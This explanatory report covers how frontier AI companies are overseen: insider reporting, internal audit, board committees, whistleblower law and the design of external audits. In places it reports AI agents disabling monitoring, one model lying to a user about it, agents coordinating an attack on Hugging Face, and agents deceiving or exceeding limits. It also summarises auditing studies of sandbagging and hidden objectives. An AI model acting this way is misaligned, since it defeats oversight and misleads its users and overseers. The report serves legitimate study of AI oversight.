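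OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a note of 9 October in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

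The researchers call these reasons a pretext. According to Balesni, OpenAI told him in his final call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for his warnings about monitoring.

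Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox from earlier work, had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

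The two sides agree on much. All three criticised the company's direction openly while they worked there. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Nobody disputes that his job included talking to METR, or that he used Signal. After the dismissals, the three sent OpenAI's leadership a letter urging it to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed.

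The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, or who received it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The public also does not know whether OpenAI has tolerated the same conduct from employees who raised no alarms, which would be the most useful thing to learn. The researchers' account would look stronger if people on product teams had sent disappearing messages to outsiders and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's would look stronger if it had dismissed others for the same lapses. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for keeping personnel files private, but doing so leaves outsiders with little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

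OpenAI distinguishes in its policy between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. This distinction is hard to apply to concerns about a secret design, because a researcher can't easily explain to an outsider why a new architecture is dangerous without revealing something about how it works. Balesni says he removed confidential details first. Even if he did, the law probably wouldn't have protected him, because California's whistleblower rules cover reports to the government or within the company but, according to a legal expert whom Nolan quotes, not reports to private groups.

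The lack of an explanation may matter more to the remaining colleagues than who is right. An employee who does not know why the three were dismissed has reason to avoid anything that might have been the cause, including frank talk with an evaluator. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer would lose shares worth $2 million if OpenAI dismissed her. If she puts the chance of dismissal for speaking frankly at 1%, the expected cost is $20,000. If the news about her colleagues raises her estimate to 10%, the expected cost is $200,000, as much as the promotion that kept the engineer quiet in the earlier example was worth.

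How far this has happened at OpenAI is uncertain. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are interested parties, and Korbak's evidence is second-hand. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. A confidential survey of its safety staff would be better evidence than any of these statements.

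Clear rules would help even if the dismissals were justified. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. That exception may keep something important from METR, but employees at least know what they may share. The three researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set out in the same way how staff may work with outside groups.

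### What insiders find first

The same episode shows why outsiders can't simply replace insiders. OpenAI's researchers read the agents' written reasoning to work out how hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face together. According to Nolan, the company then reviewed its agents' earlier activity and alerted more than 100 outside organisations to what it found. It also disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems during tasks, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. An outsider could hardly have found these cases without the company's logs.

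Insiders can also fix what they find. An engineer who notices during training that a model has begun to cheat on its tests may be able to correct the reward the same day. An evaluator who first sees the model when it is finished can recommend a change, but by then the fault may be expensive to remove. Boeing's representatives also had more time to act. Someone inside the company voiced concerns in 2016, more than two years before the FAA grounded the 737 MAX fleet in March 2019.

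Insiders sometimes speak out. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Wang, who helped to organise the idea behind it, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of staff at those companies. But signing with a thousand others is safer than objecting alone to a particular model, and a public letter about the pace of the industry does not reveal faults in any company's system.

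OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. The researchers could expose this one because the agents had left traces on someone else's website. When a fault shows up only in training logs or internal messages, the public may have to rely on an insider to report it.

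## Internal audit, board committees and protected ways to speak up

An insider who finds a fault in a training log is more likely to report it if the development team can't suppress her report or punish her for it. Companies have six main ways to protect her, and each blocks a different kind of pressure.

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting line that bypasses the team | Managers who soften a finding or sit on it | The overseer's own reluctance to speak |
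| A separate budget | A team that starves reviewers of staff or computing power | Pressure from whoever sets the new budget |
| Protection from removal | Threats to the overseer's job, pay or promotion | Friendship and shared beliefs |
| A right to documents | Write-ups that leave out awkward tests | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Power to delay a release | A launch date that makes objections futile | Reluctance to use the power |
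| A duty to record dissent | Pressure to agree quietly | Executives who read the dissent and go ahead |

A direct line to the board helps most when findings would otherwise pass through several people. In the earlier example, the board learned of only about half of the engineer's findings. Suppose she instead reports 75% of them directly to the board. If the board then hears nothing, the chance that there is a serious fault is 7.5%, compared with 12.0% before. The direct line would do harm only if the board frightened her so much that she reported fewer than half.

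None of the six protections prevents capture, so a secure job and a separate budget will probably raise the reporting rate, r, more than the detection rate, d.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Internal audit is a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board. Banks and manufacturers have long had one. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that leading AI companies need one too, partly because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone predicting or noticing them, and partly because these companies do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

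Schuett builds on the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In an AI company, the first line is the development team and its managers, who deal with risks as they build a model. The second line is the safety, security and compliance staff, who set rules for the first line and challenge its work but still answer to executives. Internal audit, the third line, examines the other two and tells the board whether it can rely on their work. Schuett had already applied the model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

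Suppose a company has a rule that every model must pass a hacking test before staff may use it. The development team runs the test, and the safety team decides what counts as a pass. An internal auditor picks ten models that staff used last year, asks for the test records, compares the dates and interviews the people who signed the forms. She finds that staff started using three of the models before they were tested. She writes this up, the managers reply with a plan and a deadline, and both documents go to a board committee. Six months later she checks whether the managers kept to the plan.

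She could do all this without knowing how to hack anything. But if the test was too easy, all ten models could have passed it on time, and she would report no problems. Internal audit is good at finding skipped checks but weaker at finding ineffective ones.

Under the profession's standards, the board approves the audit department's budget and has a say in hiring and dismissing its head, so a development team that dislikes a finding can't easily cut the auditors' funds. It is harder to keep auditors independent of senior executives, and Schuett lists capture by executives among the main limits of his proposal. He also warns that audits add friction, and that their value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that isn't working.

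*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what to audit beyond individual models, how much technical information auditors need, who should do the work, and how often. A company's own employees are less likely to leak a model's design, but an outside firm has less to lose by criticising the company. An annual audit would miss a lot at a company that releases a new model every few months. According to the paper, internal audit could help companies meet their duties under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both papers base their arguments on practice in other industries, and neither offers results from an AI company.

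### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. He left it that September. Until then, the committee could only make recommendations, but Fortune (2024) reported that it would supervise safety evaluations and could delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

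When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave these powers a firmer basis. A nonprofit now controls OpenAI's commercial company, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions and to require changes, including halting a release. On these questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's remit extends beyond catastrophes. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that it covers the whole range of safety and security issues, and the article gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

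The committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of independence than a written rule, because a committee might be afraid to use a power it has on paper. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether anyone found a fault during the extra time.

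Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board and can observe meetings of the commercial company's board. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, every other nonprofit director sat on both boards. Two directors appointed that summer run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreements required the nonprofit to have, by late October, a second director who served only on its board, and a new appointment appears to have met this condition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He attends the commercial company's board as an observer without a vote, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI,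 was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he evidently did not yet share the company's outlook.

The committee's weak point is information. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, so it depends on the people whose decisions it reviews. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. In May 2026, OpenAI employees noticed that agents in supposedly separate tests were leaving one another messages, but did not grasp what this meant. In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. Outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier events. If nobody had, its right to halt a release was no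 help, because it could not have known there was anything to ask about.

In its report, Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, treats some gaps in the public record as warning signs. But OpenAI may have given the committee more help than the company has disclosed. Either way, the committee should learn more from now on, because OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside evaluators entitle the committee to the evaluators' full reports.

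### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust oversees the company indirectly. Its five trustees help choose the company's directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. The trust doesn't review models or approve releases. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic said it expected the trust to stay out of everyday decisions and focus on extreme events and long-range issues, for example by making sure that leaders have a reason to test future models carefully when they might prefer to be first to market.

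The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time and service, according to a Quartz report from July 2026, when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them. They therefore don't profit when the company's value rises. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Christiano, and the trustees elect their successors. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who has led global health organisations.

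The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026 describes a board of seven. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders elect three. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee under an exemption from the usual stock-exchange rules, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

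In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust could therefore be sure of replacing only three of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. If it thought a planned release was reckless, it would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and a release can happen much faster than that. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's position is closer to that of OpenAI's committee.

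Critics have long suspected that others could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the trust's terms and said that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it. Anthropic had said from the start that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, because the design was an experiment and might need correcting. In June, Fortune (2026) described this power as the key difference from OpenAI's structure.

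The listing documents moved much of the power to insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz reads them as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the arrangement protects the trustees fairly well from outside investors who want quicker profits, but less well from the people whose work they are supposed to oversee. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds, mainly in law, economics, health and national security, give this view some support.

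### The OpenAI board's dispute with its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than either of these bodies. It could dismiss the chief executive, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. On 17 November four of its six members removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had hindered its work. He returned within five days. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the pressure to reinstate him came from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity.

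Helen Toner, one of the four, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes. She said the board could hardly tell whether those processes were working.

The board's evidence also had weaknesses. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the other people concerned. The directors gave the public almost no explanation when they acted, so employees and investors had little reason to take their side.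 Sutskever soon signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, the new chair, later cited the review in rejecting Toner's account.

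The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who tells it too little without having found a particular danger in a product. The summary does not settle whether Altman told the board too little, and OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed Toner's examples. On either account, the directors had no staff or regular supply of documents to check his statements against, and they ended up relying on executives who confided in them secretly.

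After the review, OpenAI added an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, which gives the board another source of information if people dare to use it.

### NASA's separate technical authority

NASA has tried a more thorough remedy since the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch that January. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that safety staff had attended discussions of the foam but had not passed on the engineers' concerns. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety work, and its managers were also responsible for the schedule.

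The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and could grant or refuse every waiver. It would have its own reporting line, direct funding from NASA headquarters, and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA changed the design several times, and by 2006 had settled on engineering, safety and medical authorities outside the programmes they check. An official who disagrees with a programme's decision can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

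The first hard test came that June, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because parts of its fuel tank might still shed foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

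The arrangement ensured that the objection reached the person responsible and that the public heard about it. It did not stop the launch, and it was not meant to take the final decision away from him. The safe return does not prove he was right, because even risky launches usually succeed.

Separation can also erode, even when the rules still require it. In 2017 GAO found that some officials with technical authority over NASA's new heavy rocket and crew capsule also held jobs in the programme. This made them partly responsible for the cost and schedule that the authority was supposed to ignore, although NASA's rules still required independence. An AI company could create the same conflict if it tried to save time by asking its head of safety to run part of a product launch.

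### Leaving, warning and the law

When every internal route fails, an insider can still tell someone outside the company, but until May 2024 OpenAI made this very expensive. The news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

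Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known of the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise within days. The threat may have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, since employees could not know that it wouldn't. Anthropic acknowledged that summer that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them.

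On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many dangers of AI are not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to welcome open debate about risk, and to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most disputed request was that companies should not punish employees who make confidential information public after other channels have failed. A company has some reason to refuse, because an employee could be wrong about the danger and would still have revealed the secret.

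OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous reporting line and forbids retaliation. That same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy and that it would not use contracts to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

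California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who sues has to show only that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report.

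The act also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This gives a safety engineer a legal way to raise a concern without going through her manager.

The act does not protect an engineer on a product team who happens to notice a problem, although California's general whistleblower law may cover her if she believes the company broke the law. Neither law covers frank talk with a private safety group, which was at issue in the October 2026 dismissals. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, go further in one respect, because they can protect someone who goes public after regulators fail to respond or when the danger is imminent.

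Legal protection also works slowly. The engineer who feared losing her shares faced an expected cost of $200,000 for speaking frankly. If she expected a court to restore half of the loss, the cost would fall to $100,000, which might still keep her quiet.

### Which protections outsiders can verify

Outsiders can most easily verify protections that appear in a law, a contract or a stock-market filing. Anyone can read SB 53, and any former employee can show a reporter the agreement she signed. Anthropic's filing sets out who elects its directors, and investors can sue if the filing is misleading. The trust's powers are therefore much easier to check now than when critics complained about its unpublished terms. The attorneys general have published what they agreed with OpenAI, but OpenAI has not published the contract that gives its committee a right of approval.

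Outsiders can only partly verify a committee's power to delay a release. The public knows that OpenAI's committee has used this power because Kolter testified under oath in a lawsuit. A company could report such delays and the reasons for them every year, though a year without any would be hard to interpret. Recorded dissent would be more informative. After the 2006 shuttle decision, the public knew that two senior officials had voted against the launch and why. AI companies could state at each release whether anyone responsible for safety had objected.

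An overseer's budget, staff and access to documents are the hardest to check, and they largely determine whether it can find anything. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding and personnel, which would reveal few trade secrets. Even with those figures, outsiders would not know whether the committee had received the documents that mattered. Someone from outside the company would have to compare what the overseers received with what the development team had.

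## How an external audit is designed: scope, access, evidence and publication

An outside auditor can check the information that a company's overseers received only if the terms of the audit allow it. Before the work starts, someone has to choose the claim to test, the standard to judge it by, the scope, and the auditor's access. The auditor then gathers and checks evidence and draws a conclusion, after which someone decides what to publish and what the company must do about the findings. If the company makes any of these decisions alone, it can weaken the audit without lying.

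Suppose a company wants an auditor to confirm, before it releases a model, that the model "did not act against instructions during internal use." The company's staff have given the model a million tasks over three months, mostly writing code and running experiments, and have kept a log of each.

### Claim, standard and scope

The company usually drafts the claim, and its wording affects what the audit covers. "This model" could mean only the final version, even if staff used three earlier versions for most of the period. The auditor should ask the company to name every version, the dates and the teams involved, but may have little power to insist. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

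The audit standard determines what counts as acting against instructions and how much evidence is enough. A company that sets the standard alone could count only actions that caused damage. An agent that broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then did nothing harmful would pass. The two scales in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) would catch such a case. They rate real incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and by what it did to avoid detection. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their criteria in advance, drawing on laws, industry standards and the company's own promises. They acknowledge that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist yet.

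The scope determines how many of the million tasks the conclusion covers. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen logs and finds no violation. If 1,000 of the million tasks had involved a violation, a sample of that size would have missed them all only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). She can therefore be fairly confident that there were fewer than 1,000 violations, but she can't conclude that there were none. To rule out ten violations with the same confidence, she would have to read about 260,000 logs, and to rule out a single one, 950,000. These figures also assume that she recognises every violation she reads.

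A narrower scope weakens the conclusion further. If the company provides only the logs of the coding team, which set 400,000 of the tasks, the auditor can say nothing about the other 600,000. If the company picks the 3,000 logs itself, she can say only that those 3,000 were clean. Leaving out long, difficult tasks could hide most of the violations, because METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. If the auditor may test only the finished model, she can report how it behaved in her tests but not how it behaved in the company.

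Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an *abstraction error*. An auditor's finding that the flagship model is well controlled might be correct even though staff use a riskier model with broader permissions. A model may also be safe in a chat window but unsafe once engineers connect it to other software and let it run for hours. Even adding a tool or loosening a filter can make a finding out of date.

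### What each kind of access reveals

The company normally decides what access the auditor gets, because it holds the model and the records. Each kind of access below would help the auditor with the example claim in a different way. *Weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Set the model tasks and see whether it breaks instructions | What it did in real internal use |
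| Reasoning traces | Read how the model arrived at an action | Motives that the written reasoning leaves out |
| Weights | Study the model's inner workings, or retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour | What it did in the past |
| Training data | Look for examples that taught it to break rules | Whether it learned from them |
| Code | Check its permissions and whether the logging software covers every task | Whether staff switched the logging off |
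| Internal records | Read logs, incident reports and messages | Anything nobody recorded |
| Staff | Ask about incidents that nobody wrote down | What people don't know or are afraid to say |

Researchers often sort access into *black-box* (the auditor sends queries and reads the answers), *white-box* (the auditor can examine the model's internals in full) and *grey-box* (something in between). Papers use "grey-box" in different ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the internals, such as some of the values the model computes as it runs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of the tools an agent used, but not to the weights.

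The logs are far more useful for checking the example claim, because they show what the model did last month. If an auditor reports only that she had "grey-box access", readers can't tell whether she saw them. *AI Forensics* describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator who arrives after an incident. That regulator can see more only if whoever holds the model cooperates.

### Experiments on access

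More access should raise the detection rate, d, but researchers have only begun to measure by how much. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams with different levels of access investigate it without knowing the objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho recount the experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

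This design cannot show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference, because the successful team had both. The other team may also have failed because its members were less skilled or less lucky. The game did not include models that were built to look suspicious but had nothing wrong with them, so it could not show how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly in tests (*sandbagging*), while the others merely had odd habits. Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internals, and then 80 more in which they could also train the models. They misjudged most of the models both times, although training them helped. Many of their early mistakes were false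 alarms.

The experiment had only one group of auditors, and they faced people who were trying to fool them. Their deception makes the experiment a fair test of an audit at a dishonest company, but faults that arise by accident may be easier to find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench* so that they could run more audits. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With its best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to complete, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs without examining the model's internals. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models but not others, and one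 cut the success rate to 22.3%.

If an auditor with these detection rates reported everything she found and raised no false alarms, a clean report would lower a 20% starting risk to 13.9% if she used ordinary chat, and to 9.5% if she used the best tool. Both results are optimistic because the agent could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right.

Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection program. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups equally, but access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who had reported a false answer. For spotting lies by language models, seeing a single internal layer brought most of the benefit. An auditor who is refused the weights might therefore negotiate for more queries or computing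 power, depending on what she wants to know. But the auditors in this study were small neural networks, and two of the three tasks used small, purpose-built models, so the trade-offs may be very different at a large AI company.

The auditors in these experiments had no logs of a model's past work and could not question staff, and the example claim depends mostly on those two sources of evidence.

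### Checking the evidence

A company that selects the evidence can mislead an auditor with genuine documents. The auditor should therefore draw her own sample of logs and check that none are missing from the full set. If she has logs for 1 million tasks but data-centre records show enough computing for 1.1 million, she should ask what happened to the other 100,000 logs. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check *compute accounting*. It is technically difficult, and they expect auditors in shorter engagements to rely on the company's account of its computing use. They also want auditors to rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model under audit is the one in use.

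Staff who are not afraid to talk can point the auditor to incidents that can't be explained from the logs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends private interviews that employees can trust to be anonymous. An interview would be worth much less if a manager were in the room or had picked the interviewees.

A company can also narrow the evidence by fixing the questions in advance. METR's three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had to keep to seven questions agreed with OpenAI, and the terms gave them no right to pursue others that came up as they read the logs. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope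 when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor should write the conclusion herself. The company can correct factual errors and add context, but she should record its objections so that readers of the full report can see what changed and why.

### Eight principles and four levels of assurance

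Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on eight principles. Auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They should examine the company as a whole, have deep but secure access, say how much assurance they can give, and update their conclusions as systems change. They should also be independent experts, use methods that another auditor could repeat, and communicate the results clearly.

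The proposal defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to describe how much assurance an audit gives. The table applies them to the example claim.

| Level | Typical time and access | What a clean audit could establish | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, reasoning traces, some documents | The model followed instructions in tests, and the documents mention no violation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
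| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The sampled logs are clean, and staff followed the monitoring rules where the auditor checked | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to models, records and staff, with automated monitoring | Serious violations anywhere in the company are unlikely | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
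| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | The same, even if the company tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the two lowest levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, may catch a company's mistakes and carelessness but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could follow perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, but only with significant investment. The levels, which they call preliminary sketches, rank effort and access, and nobody can yet convert them into values of d.

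### Publication and follow-up

If the company alone decides what to publish, it can announce good results and withhold bad ones. Homewood and colleagues describe options ranging from saying nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report with planned repairs. The second option would be nearly useless for the example claim, because readers could not tell whether the auditor had read 3,000 logs or 30.

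Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would attest that the summary was fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions. Even a small redaction can mislead readers. For example, if the company removed the words "coding team only" as confidential, readers would think the conclusion covered all internal use.

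Someone must also decide what happens after a bad finding. If the company decides alone, it could release the model on schedule even after the auditor discovers that an agent twice switched off a monitoring tool. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies delay certain actions until they have fixed failures in key areas. The auditor should then test the fix, since the team that made it will want to declare it finished.

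A clean conclusion also needs follow-up. Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the model version, safety settings and use it covers, and to expire or be reviewed again if any of these changes materially. If staff switched to a new version a week after the example audit, they could no longer rely on its conclusion.

### Does a company follow its own safety framework?

Many AI developers have published a *safety framework*, a document that sets out how the company will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Twelve had done so by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission outside *compliance reviews*, which check whether the company follows its framework. An *adequacy review* assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough.

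Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will monitor all internal use of new models. A compliance reviewer, like the internal auditor described earlier, would check that staff ran the monitoring software and read its alerts. An adequacy reviewer might stage a few violations to see whether the software caught them.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to adequacy reviews, because they assess the company's argument that a risk is low. In March 2026 METR published one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier such review by METR among the first audits at AAL-1.

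Vague promises are hard to check. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking promises into *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. A company might promise to keep its *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, accurate after release. The controls could include naming two people to watch for changes and reviewing threats every three months. Controls make the reviewer's answers more consistent, but a company that writes its own can pick ones it already meets.

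In the simplest review Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, and the company announces only that a review took place. The firm would learn how the company plans to govern itself but little about what staff do. In the most thorough version, the accountants work with AI experts, read internal messages and system logs, and test the models, and the company publishes a summary. Pairing them makes sense because accountants know how to check compliance but have little experience with frontier AI, and the reverse is true of evaluators such as METR.

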